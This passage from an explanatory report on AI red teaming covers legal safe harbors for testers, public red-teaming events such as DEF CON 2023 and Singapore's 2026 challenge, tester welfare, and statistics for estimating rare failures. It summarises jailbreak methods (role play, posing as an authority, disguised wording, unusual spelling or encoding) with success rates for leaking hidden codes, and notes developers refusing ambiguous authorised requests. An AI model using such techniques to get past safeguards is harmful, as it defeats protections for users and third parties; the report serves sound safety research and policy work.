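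This works reasonably well for lawsuits, since a court looks at the evidence afterwards. It works less well for decisions about blocking accounts. A company monitoring prompts has to make those decisions before anyone has had a chance to report anything, when it can't yet tell a researcher from a harasser.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. A university, government body or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own account, taking responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already let the University of Michigan act as an intermediary for research on its users' data. Alternatively, the company could keep suspending suspicious accounts but decide appeals within a fixed time, explain its decisions and preferably let an outsider review them.

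Advance approval suits an academic with a research plan, but it creates a new gatekeeper, and the researchers admit that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude their critics. The developer also knows who the registered testers are. If a tester's account has different filters from everyone else's, even by accident, she no longer sees what the public sees. The Reuters reporters would have had good reason to avoid registering. An appeals process lets journalists and independent testers start without asking permission, but they may wait weeks to get an account back, and the company may have changed the product by then.

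For ordinary red teaming, the risk that bad actors would exploit a safe harbor seems small. They would have to behave like researchers to benefit, and the company could still ban them and the police could still arrest them. The more serious objections are that companies would have to pay for appeals staff and that reviewers would sometimes be wrong.

### What companies have adopted

The proposal had some effect before it was published. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic research on model safety, though it was still somewhat unclear which research qualified.

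In January 2026 HackerOne introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a voluntary framework. Companies that adopt it promise, among other things, not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else makes a claim over it. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. The framework covers AI safety and other unintended behaviour as well as security, so it includes many flaws that the Justice Department's policy leaves out.

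The framework binds only the companies that adopt it, and it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. A researcher would also have to check what each company means by "authorised", since a company may allow tests of its customer-service chatbot but not its image tool. HackerOne earns money from companies that invite this kind of testing, so it gains if they adopt the framework. Its customers may well be the companies that were already least likely to sue.

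Johnson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. As of January 2026, OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network through applications, commissioned their work and decided which of them to use. Some contributed as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could also apply to a separate programme for work on safety and misuse. An outsider who wanted to study a question that OpenAI hadn't asked still needed the company's approval.

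Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith security research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability to report. Researchers could do only what was "minimally required" to prove the flaw existed, and could not reveal it without notice from the company. Anthropic said it fully supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

The minimum-proof rule makes sense for a security hole, because opening one locked file proves the hole exists and copying a thousand more would only do damage. But a single example can't answer many public-interest questions. Measuring a small bias or a rare harm, for instance, can take thousands of queries. Under a policy written for security flaws, that many queries could look excessive even when the statistics require them.

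### Ten state bills

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states as of August. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbor for authorised, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

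The article is mainly about people who use a model as a tool, for example to look for holes in a hospital's network with the hospital's permission, rather than people who test the model itself. The two activities overlap because red teamers often use one model to write attacks on another, which they can't do if the first model refuses anything resembling an attack.

Disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers' legal protection, argues that the laws could make such refusals more common, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to turn down an ambiguous request and little reason to check whether the user has permission. Disclose.io labels this as an inference, and the labs were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. California's law and those modelled on it also mostly set the threshold for a disaster at more than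 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, far beyond anything an authorised test would cause. Disclose.io replies that companies build their filters around what a model could do in the worst case, so an ordinary tester may run into them anyway.

Connecticut's law comes closest to helping. It defines a cyberattack as damaging access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so an authorised test doesn't count as a cyberattack. But a developer can refuse to help with the test, because the definition doesn't require it to treat authorised testers differently.

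### Child sexual abuse imagery in US law

If a developer tests whether its image generator can produce sexual images of children and it does, the tester may have created an illegal image. AI-generated child sexual abuse images are generally illegal in the US, with some legal complications. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that, as of September 2025, federal law gave companies and researchers no protection for such tests.

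Developers and charities therefore test indirectly or hold back. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, told Mithani that it would do more of this research if it could. One of its engineers, David Rust-Smith, described "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can legally store and review the material. In 2024 several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed to Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for this kind of imagery, although they had no clear legal permission to do it in the most direct way.

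Few companies talk about what testing they do, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that the company's in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material but gave no details of the method. This secrecy is understandable, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether a company tests carefully within the law or has decided not to test.

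The legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders have no such restraint. She wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that lets companies test for these images without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department could also announce that it won't prosecute, as it did for security research, or the president could issue an order. A later administration could cancel either one. Private agreements between the department and individual companies wouldn't work for a whole industry.

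The law would have to be federal because a state can't shield anyone from federal prosecution. Arkansas's statute on possessing abuse material includes an exception for adversarial testing, and some other states have done something similar. But federal law is stricter, so a tester who complies with the Arkansas exception could still commit a federal crime.

Offenders might pose as safety staff to take advantage of a safe harbor, so Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. That would make the safe harbor much harder to abuse, but it would also exclude independent testers. An outside evaluator would need the developer's agreement before starting, so the developer would again choose who examines its product and on what terms. This restriction is probably justified for these images, because a mistaken grant of immunity could protect someone producing abuse material.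 It would be a bad model for research on hiring bias, where nobody needs protection from the test itself.

The proposal is also politically difficult. Pfefferkorn has encountered the view in Congress that protecting these tests would help large technology companies, and that "Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped". Companies would benefit, since they could improve their products with less legal risk. But the present law also gives careless companies an excuse not to test, which does nothing for the children in the images. Congress could protect testing without changing companies' liability for releasing dangerous models.

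### Other countries' criminal law

Testers who work across borders can't rely on one country's rules. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) looks at how US and British law differ.

In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) worked through invented cases with two public prosecutors in Germany who specialise in cybercrime. They concluded that liability depends mainly on intent. The main offender is usually the user who asks for the image, but the person responsible for the model, who may be a developer or an academic, can be liable for helping. Any charges would be against individuals, because German criminal law does not apply to companies.

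Intent here means acting knowingly or willingly, so a tester who deliberately asks for an illegal picture acts with intent. Wanting to make the model safer wouldn't necessarily help her unless an exception covered the work. Under the same analysis, researchers who publish models have a reason to test and moderate them, since the quality of a model's safeguards can affect its provider's liability. The paper is an interpretation of the law, not a record of prosecutions, and doesn't establish how often anyone would bring such a case.

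### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has gone furthest towards a legal solution. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for such material or ran serious legal risks if they did. As a result, they couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. The government first planned to allow tests only for child abuse images. In November 2025 it extended the plan to grooming advice, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

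Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on June 29, 2026. They let a minister make regulations that create a defence, which only people authorised by the minister can use. Without both the regulations and that authorisation, a charity or developer that began testing would take the same legal risk as before.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, and the minister can change, suspend or withdraw it. Breaking a condition can be a crime punishable by a fine. Testers may also have to pay fees to cover the government's costs, and these fees might matter to a small charity, though hardly to a large developer.

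The possible defences cover many offences, including making or possessing indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images of adults. They also cover a new offence aimed at models that offenders have adapted to produce child abuse images. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), authorised organisations could possess such models to find out what they can do. Without a defence, a researcher who obtained one to study it could face up to five years in prison.

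The list doesn't include the offence of making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images, which the Home Office covers in its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Someone who modifies a model to test how easily it becomes a "nudify" app may therefore need other protection. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation.

*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the government will authorise "a small number" of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online, as one that ministers could choose. The institute and the Home Office planned to consult child safety groups, police, companies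 and academics on the detailed safeguards.

Britain decides in advance who may test, whereas the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed would be open to anyone who follows the rules, with a judgement afterwards if somebody objects. The difference is reasonable, because a tester who gets a chatbot to insult someone can delete the reply, while a leaked abuse image can circulate for years and may show a real child's face. Independence is a harder problem, because if ministers authorise only developers, the companies will still be testing themselves. Charities like the Internet Watch Foundation could provide an outside check if they had access to models before release and could publish what they found, but the act guarantees neither.

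### Leaks, tester welfare and the missing duty

Limiting the number of testers makes it harder for an offender to become one, but staff at an approved organisation could still misuse or lose the material. The act leaves ministers to decide, through regulations and the conditions of each authorisation, how testers store images, when they must destroy them and who may see them.

The work can also distress the people who do it. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government's expert group would look at how to support these researchers and prevent leaks. But limiting researchers' exposure can leave a finding dependent on one person's judgement, as in Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok.

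Even a well-run scheme will address only part of the problem. The AI Security Institute expects offenders to go on misusing models after release, especially those they can download and run at home. A test before release can show that a model refuses certain requests, but someone with a copy of the weights may be able to remove the refusals. The institute also wants controls on how people train, share and host models.

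Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Some developers were presumably held back by the law and will apply for authorisation as soon as they can. Others may have used the legal risk as an excuse to avoid an expensive and unpleasant job. They will lose that excuse once authorisation is available, but Sections 111 and 112 do not require them to apply.

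## Recruiting people and running a public exercise

In a public exercise, people from outside the industry red team AI systems at an organised event. This avoids most of the legal problems, because the developers agree in advance to let people attack their models and nobody risks losing an account. But the organiser has to get the developers to agree, and they attach conditions.

Whom to invite depends on what the organiser wants to learn. Members of a group are the best judges of whether a joke about them is cruel, but a climate scientist may be needed to notice a real statistic used in a misleading context. An open invitation can bring in people nobody thought to ask, though it mostly reaches people who already follow the subject. Amari, a community college student at the DEF CON event in 2023, told Singh and colleagues that "a lot of people from my community" had never heard of it.

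Organisers also have to choose between giving testers a fixed list of harms and letting them search openly. One practitioner who liked to provide a list noticed that people "often lean back on that list" even when organisers encourage them to look further.

A competition keeps people interested and suits mixed abilities, since beginners can pick the easy tasks. But it needs a rule for deciding who has won, and that rule is easier to write when the task is to make a model reveal a password than when it is to make the model tell an offensive joke. Participants can discuss whether a joke is offensive, but a discussion takes longer and produces fewer results to count.

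### Eight developers at DEF CON

The 2023 event nearly didn't happen. Sven Cattell, one of its organisers, explains why in the *Generative Red Team Recap* from AI Village, the community that runs the AI area at DEF CON. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting its worst replies online. The companies' lawyers and press officers saw hackers' offers to find more as part of the attack, and by the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel.

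Austin Carson, whose organisation SeedAI campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the plan with a trial for 30 students from Houston Community College at the SXSW festival in Texas. The White House science office liked the trial, and the companies rejoined. In the negotiations, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and to wait six months after the event before disclosing flaws.

Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models. Over two and a half days in August, 2,244 people exchanged roughly 165,000 messages with them in 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The participants included 220 community college students. Each person got a 50-minute session and chose from a *Jeopardy!*-style board of 21 challenges. If everyone used one full session,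 they averaged about eight conversations of about six minutes each. People can try a trick in that time, but they can't find out how a chatbot treats someone who confides in it for a month.

ITPro Today reports that contestants sent 2,702 submissions to the graders, or about one for every six or seven conversations. Contestants were trying to cause failures and picked the results they thought would score, and the graders rejected some of them, so that ratio isn't a failure rate. The organisers found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods.

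The organisers' most useful finding is that the most successful methods were hard to tell from ordinary prompting (their summary is reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024). Contestants asked for a story or a role play, or spoke as if they were an authority on the subject, and the model responded accordingly. People routinely tell chatbots about their opinions and circumstances, so an innocent user could steer a model towards a false answer without noticing. The contest doesn't establish how often this happens, but testers of ordinary use now have something specific to look for.

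### Grading and the dataset

Grading was harder than it looked from the scoreboard. At a rehearsal at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, participants generated about 10,000 replies in an hour. Cattell couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could do the first sorting but more than one should decide the final grades. The rehearsal used about one grader for every five participants, a large staffing need that an organiser could easily overlook.

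Accepted submissions at DEF CON averaged 8.68 turns, against 10.29 for all conversations. Accepted conversations were shorter than rejected ones in 15 of the 20 challenges that Cattell compared, and the other five challenges were more subjective. He recommends limiting the number of turns in easier or more objective challenges, so that people try a dozen approaches instead of pursuing one. Extending the limit to contested harms would be unwise, since a reply may be objectionable only because of earlier turns.

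The organisers put the conversations online in a dataset they called "semi-public" and suggested that companies use it to measure things like refusals. They didn't label the conversations by developer. The models also weren't equivalent, because some were research versions with little safety training and others had extra filters. So the data can help researchers study chatbots in general, but it can't help anyone compare companies or press a particular one to fix a flaw.

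Companies were involved at almost every stage. Google lent the laptops, and Scale AI, whose customers included most of the developers, ran the testing platform. Two of the organisations behind the final report, Cohere and Google, had an interest in its findings, and all the partners received it in advance for review. The organisers say their analysis was independent, and nothing suggests that anyone softened it. But the anonymity mattered more than any edit could have, because it ensured that no finding would embarrass a particular company. Accepting that condition was defensible for a first attempt, since the event probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, but it would be harder to defend now that developers have seen that such an event does them little damage.

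AI Village's later events in the same series were closer to formal evaluation. *To Err is AI* (2024) explains that the organisers of the 2024 event wanted to learn from how security researchers report flaws while allowing for AI's unpredictability. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the event as "less flashy and more procedural". The more procedural format probably made the findings more useful but the event harder for newcomers.

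### Scientists in London

The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes an event that recruited participants for their subject knowledge. In October 2023 the society and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had also co-organised the DEF CON event, brought together 40 postgraduates in health and climate science, without screening them for technical skill. Each played two of four characters in turn: a Good Samaritan who spreads falsehoods while meaning well, a profiteer, an attention seeker, and an operator running an influence campaign. Experts in both fields had helped write the tasks.

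In under two hours the students collected more than 260 replies from Meta's Llama 2, most of which contained apparent misinformation. The model usually refused to repeat familiar falsehoods about COVID-19 or climate change, but it did much worse on less familiar topics. When one student asked it to advertise an imaginary clean-burning oil product, it invented statistics and credited one of them to "EPA Data". It told another student that there was "no such thing as 'long Covid'", presumably because the term covers several conditions. It also used real facts in misleading contexts, which a non-expert would find much harder to spot than an outright falsehood.

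Participants got more disinformation out of the model when they played a malicious character than when they played the Good Samaritan. The characters had different tasks, so this result doesn't show that well-meaning users are safe. The society acknowledges that the exercise covered one model, in English, with students from one city. According to TIME, Meta sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its safeguards. The students said they had gained confidence in using such models in their own work, which is a benefit, but not the one the public most needed from the event.

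### Greenwood

Black Tech Street, a Tulsa, Oklahoma organisation, took more than 75 people from the city to DEF CON in 2023 (ImpactTulsa's *Unleashing AI’s Potential and Diversity* (2023)). On February 22 and 23, 2024, it held its own event with SeedAI in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa. Carson said they chose the district for its history and for Black Tech Street's plan to make it a centre of Black innovation in AI. He also promised that the event would inform government decision-makers, according to Business Wire's *SeedAI’s Hack the Future Series Builds on the Success*.

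The organisers called the Greenwood exercise purple teaming. In security, a purple team combines the red team that attacks with the blue team that defends. Participants tested language models and also practised using them. In one challenge, they used a model to plan a business launch, including the finances, marketing and product roadmap. Tyrance Billingsley II, the founder of Black Tech Street, told The Black Wall Street Times (2024) that he wanted to show how a model could make someone better at their job without replacing them.

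An exercise that teaches people to use a product while asking them to criticise it can turn into a sales demonstration. But someone who relies on a model for a business plan has a reason to care whether its figures are right. She is also more likely to come across the errors that would harm her than a participant who is trying to win points by making the model swear.

### A model for whole countries

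In October 2025, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues proposed in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that governments regularly run public red-teaming exercises. A public body would work with an outside organisation, recruit testers from the whole country or region, and invite developers to submit their products. The paper describes three pilots from late 2024, all of which Humane Intelligence helped run.

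For the first pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened an online contest to every adult living in the country, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers. For the second, the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to a security conference, where they attacked office software from four companies. These testers also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful to them. The third pilot, in Singapore, recruited participants from nine countries to look for cultural stereotypes in several languages.

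Kennedy and colleagues argue that a government partner gives the public more influence over the agenda, and that small companies would get a red team they couldn't otherwise afford. The argument about small companies is convincing, because a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on somebody else's model may have nobody to test it. The argument about the agenda is weaker, because companies applied to take part in the second pilot, so a developer with something to hide could choose not to apply. The US government partner also remained anonymous. Ranking people by score finds those who are best at breaking a model, and they may not be the best at recognising harm.

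The researchers say the pilots produced meaningful results, but their short paper gives no count of the flaws that testers found or companies fixed. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence and one for the Singapore agency that ran the third pilot, so they are partly assessing their own events. The enrolment figures do show that ordinary residents will sign up for such exercises without a famous hacker conference to attract them.

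### Fourteen countries in Singapore

Singapore held a second challenge from January 19 to 21, 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, describes it in its *Challenge Report* (2026). More than 80 people took part by invitation. Institutes in 14 Asian countries nominated testers with backgrounds in AI, security, linguistics and sociology, who each spoke English and a language of their region.

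The testers had a training session and practised on a sample app. They then had three hours to try to make seven simulated apps each leak a hidden code. Each app had an English version and a regional-language version. Everybody succeeded at least once in each language, but only six people solved all the tasks in both.

| How testers tried to get the code | Attempts that worked in English | Attempts that worked in regional languages |
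|---|---|---|
| Wording that disguised their intent | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority and other social cues | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

The regional versions were much weaker against unusual spelling and somewhat weaker against disguised wording. The difference was negligible on technical tasks, and social cues worked better in English. One tester got a secret out of an app on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts in English. A method that worked in Vietnamese didn't work as well on apps in other languages, such as Malay, so a company can't test one Asian language and assume the rest are similar.

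These percentages come from two fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. Testers also faced the same seven tasks in both languages, and what they learned in one may have helped them in the other. Still, the large gaps support IMDA's advice to test safeguards separately in each language, with native speakers.

In the first challenge, people were asked which stereotypes they found harmful, whereas in the second they had to find a code, which has only one right answer. This made scoring simple and fair, but the testers' views about acceptable behaviour no longer mattered much, though they did get a feedback session afterwards. The rules also banned collaboration during the contest, so people who had travelled from 14 countries couldn't discuss their findings until it was over.

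### Collecting feedback or letting people deliberate

Organisers may want feedback from the public to use as data, such as prompts, ratings and examples of bad replies, which engineers can turn into filters or test scores. Or they may want people to deliberate by looking at what a system does, arguing about whether it is acceptable and deciding who should answer for it.

Suppose 200 job seekers test software that ranks applications. If the organiser only wants data, they submit invented CVs and mark the rankings that seem unfair. Their involvement ends there, and the developer adjusts the model until the complaints fall. If the same people deliberate, they can compare their results, question an employer and an employment lawyer, and discuss whether software should ever count a career break against an applicant. Some of them will think it should. They publish their conclusions and disagreements,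 and ask the employer to respond.

Data is enough for many flaws, such as leaked bank details, but more of it won't settle a disagreement about the harm itself. If people deliberate without testing, though, they can spend a day arguing about something the software doesn't do.

Samantha, an AI governance specialist who helped organise a public event, told Singh and colleagues that the public doesn't care how developers design AI, because "they just want to be protected". She is probably right about most of the engineering. But somebody has to decide what people need protecting from, and people disagreed about this when Google changed Gemini's pictures.

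By this standard, Singapore's 2026 challenge and DEF CON both mostly collected data. The pilot at the security conference came a little closer to deliberation, because its testers also assessed NIST's list of risks. In the AI Democracy Projects, election officials judged the answers themselves, but voters did not.

All these exercises tested models or apps that already existed, so participants could ask for a filter but could hardly ask for a different product. People don't always need a working model to spot a problem. A few dozen women who post photographs on X could have looked at a sketch of the screen and explained what was wrong with an "Edit Image" button.

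### What participants thought

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from participants. Zuri, the student who suspected companies of harvesting data at DEF CON, also liked the idea of changing who has power over AI. She was partly worried about consent. She said people might give away personal information "unwillingly or unknowingly", and that this information would be worth more to the companies than their opinions.

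The public dataset is a partial answer, because researchers can use the conversations too, but it doesn't answer her point about consent. The worry about privacy was reasonable, because a change to the login system at DEF CON briefly put users' email addresses and passwords into web addresses, and from there into security logs. Cattell says the organisers promptly removed the passwords from their logs, and Scale assured them that it had cleaned its own.

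An organiser can deal with most of this before testing starts. Participants should know who will keep their conversations, whether developers may train models on them, and how to withdraw. Testers who need to mention an illness or an address can invent one.

Zuri also thought the event made the companies look "really cool". All eight could take credit for submitting to public scrutiny, and none had to answer for a particular bad reply because the organisers had hidden which model was which. It would be fairer to name the models once the agreed delay had passed.

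A participant in Greenwood, who chose the pseudonym Whistledown, thought the tasks were too advanced, putting the skill in the room at "level zero to level one" and comparing the event to giving "caviar to a baby". That is one person's view, and the Houston students apparently enjoyed their exercise. But the complaint reflects a recurring mistake, in which organisers recruit people for their life experience and then give them tasks that reward experience with prompts. IMDA gave even its expert testers a training session. Beginners need training more than experts do, and they could also start by discussing what has gone wrong when they used AI at work or school.

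Organisers' best-supported reply to these criticisms is that the exercises educate people. GNAReddy, another DEF CON participant, said many of her peers planned to go back to college and work on generative AI. Gavin, a security practitioner, thought people learned caution when they saw how easily they could make a model say anything. Both effects are valuable, but they help the public live with flawed products without making anyone repair them. Companies can also benefit by gaining knowledgeable customers.

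Another reply is that outsiders find things insiders miss. Luke, who works on AI safety and governance, argued for inviting community colleges because each has its own odd local problems, and imagined one on an eroding coast whose students are loggers and metalworkers. The London students' misleading facts and the gaps between languages in Singapore support his argument better than the DEF CON results do, because the testers in London and Singapore knew something that a typical engineer in California doesn't.

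Public events also train new testers. The conference that followed the NIST contest drew its participants from the contest, and Cattell had wanted DEF CON to enlarge the small group of people who understand both security and machine learning. It is unclear whether many of these people go on to test for the public, since the companies are hiring from the same group.

Participants often hear little about what developers did with their findings. David, a contractor on one red-teaming exercise, told Singh and colleagues that the developers said they might use the testers' prompts to update safety filters. He never learned whether they had. Hired consultants rarely find out either, and volunteers have even less claim on a developer's attention. Organisers could require developers who take part to send participants a short written reply by a fixed date.

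### Paying the testers

DEF CON's winners received a graphics processor from NVIDIA, and Singapore's top scorers got token prizes. In a competition for skilled testers that the company Gray Swan ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, the top ten each won about $2,600 to $9,300 in total (Gray Swan). Prizes attract experts and cost the organiser a predictable amount, but they are a poor way to recruit people who can't afford an unpaid day, because nearly all entrants win nothing.

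Paying every participant would have cost little by the industry's standards. If each of the 2,244 people who took part at DEF CON used a full session, they gave 1,870 hours in total. Paying them $20 an hour would have cost about $37,000, or under $5,000 for each developer. Travel and lost wages would add a good deal, though some hackers would have taken part unpaid. But the sum is small enough that cost alone doesn't explain why public testing relies on volunteers.

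Most red teaming happens outside public events, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes who does it. Employees have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment or discuss it publicly. Outside experts sometimes work for "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars" (API credits are free use of the company's models). Companies also send the work to contractors, often overseas, where testers tend to have less protection and it is harder to find out how their employers treat them.

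The researchers work at Microsoft, which has its own red team, but their essay is an argument and draws on no inside information about the company. They compare red teaming to the early years of content moderation, when staff at social media companies removed posts by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Those staff were mostly engineers who didn't resemble the people using their sites, and they often underestimated harms to women and minorities. AI companies readily say that their models will produce harmful content, but they explain much less often how they decide what counts as harmful.

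Hiring a more varied group of testers helps only if the developer takes their judgement into account. It can also burden those testers, because a company may rely on its few minority employees to find everything that might offend people like them. Gillespie and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can become exploitative. A volunteer who spends an afternoon provoking a chatbot into insulting her family is doing the developer a service, and she should at least be able to choose a different subject.

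### Disturbing work

Red teamers sometimes have to think like the people they are guarding against. A tester may read about how abusers approach children, invent a plan, type it in and check whether the reply would have helped an abuser. One red teamer said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work". Gillespie and colleagues think this can cause moral injury, the distress people feel when they act against their own principles, even for a good reason.

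They acknowledge that there is little research on red teamers themselves. One recent study found that red teamers, content moderators and data labellers face similar psychological difficulties. Their other evidence is largely about moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued their employers. The comparison with moderators is reasonable for people who test for child abuse or terrorism content all day, but much less so for someone checking a chatbot's answers about tax rules.

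To avoid distressing participants, Cattell's team dropped an early plan to test image generators, because pictures disturb people more than text does. In a trial, an open-source model had answered the prompt "My kids are 3, 5, and 6" with a detailed story about a kidnapping. The organisers avoided common triggers at DEF CON and had a therapist on call, but nobody asked for help. Cattell concluded that commercial text models probably don't pose this risk.

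Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help and not ask for it, because they are ashamed or don't recognise what is wrong. Cattell may well be right about a single 50-minute session, but an employer can learn almost nothing from his experience about staff who do this work every week. For them, the effects may build up slowly, and seeing the therapist may mean missing a target.

Any organiser can offer warnings, breaks and a free choice of topics at little cost. Gillespie and colleagues think support from other testers may help most, but some confidentiality agreements forbid people to talk about their work. Employers could exempt conversations with colleagues and therapists from those agreements. Asking staff to report their mood is riskier, because a manager could use the records to decide whom to replace.

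Developers increasingly use AI to write the attacks, which spares people some of the worst material. Workers still have to check the results that the software can't classify, which may be the most disturbing. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make these workers easier to overlook, and that companies will then spend less on looking after them.

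## Measuring and reporting what was found

Testing often produces a single bad reply. The developer can dismiss it as a fluke, and may be right, because a model's output is partly random and the same answer might never appear again. To be convincing, a tester has to show how often the failure happens and whom it hurts.

TenantBrief is an invented product that summarises rental applications for landlords. A woman tells a tenants' group that a landlord turned her down because of an eviction that never happened. A tester at the group uploads a similar made-up application and gets a summary that mentions an eviction, although nothing in the file does. This kind of error is a third-party harm because it hurts applicants, who don't use the product themselves.

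### From one bad reply to evidence

The tester first saves the exact request, the reply, the date and the product version, if she can see one. Companies can change online products without telling users, so the flaw may look different next week. She then repeats the request in a fresh session. One clean retry doesn't rule out the flaw, because a flaw that appears one time in 20 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten retries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that many prompts have a small chance of producing dangerous instructions even when the model nearly always refuses.

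Next she changes one thing at a time, such as the applicant's name, job or previous addresses. Suppose the false evictions seem to appear when the address history has a gap. She needs new applications to check this, because she chose the original one after it failed, and counting it would inflate the rate. She writes 200 applications with gaps, runs each once and finds false evictions in 11. That is 5.5%, and with a sample this size the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%.

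Testers need to judge an error's severity separately from its frequency. If a summary falsely reports an eviction, the applicant can lose a home, and she can't correct the error if she never sees the summary. A misspelt street name would matter far less, even if it appeared in half the summaries.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester had earlier run 300 applications with complete address histories and found nothing wrong. If the tool fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

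p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tries, p is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 clean results in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here. Medical researchers use the same formula when nobody in a small trial has a side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of patients. For 300 tries, the result is 1%.

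The expected number of failures in practice is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, as in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026).

| Clean tries | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures still possible in a million similar uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

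These are upper limits, and the real number of failures could be zero. But a company that reports no failures in 300 tests hasn't ruled out 10,000 failures a day.

A clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, is stronger evidence of safety when the harm would otherwise be common. Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, calculates the difference in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. In the calculation, a developer says it has halved a model's failure rate, and a tester gets no failures from 520 prompts. If the old rate was 1%, that result is about 14 times as likely from the repaired model as from the old one. If the old rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so the tester has learned almost nothing about whether the repair worked. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are big enough to test for common harms but far too small for rare,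 catastrophic ones.

A red team's skill can make up for a small number of attacks. Kaur imagines a red team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team would be as informative as roughly 4,400 prompts that test for a one-in-a-thousand harm without producing it. But nobody knows those two percentages for a real red team.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast rare failures. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing a bad reply, take the ten riskiest prompts, and extrapolate to a much larger number of uses. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That accuracy is useful for deciding what to fix first but too rough to certify a product. Their forecasts for the single riskiest prompt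 were too low about a third of the time. The version of the method that takes the least computation needs the probability the model assigns to each word, which outside evaluators often can't see.

### When the test doesn't resemble real use

The 1% limit applies only to uses like the ones in the test, and all 300 of the clean applications had complete address histories. If 30% of real applicants have a gap, and the tool invents an eviction for 5.5% of them, it fails on 1.65% of all applications even if it handles the others perfectly. That is 16,500 false evictions in a million summaries, when the 1% limit implies at most 10,000. Testing another 3,000 complete histories would make the limit more misleading, because it would fall to about 0.1% while the real rate stayed the same.

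The tries also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one application are closer to one try than to 300.

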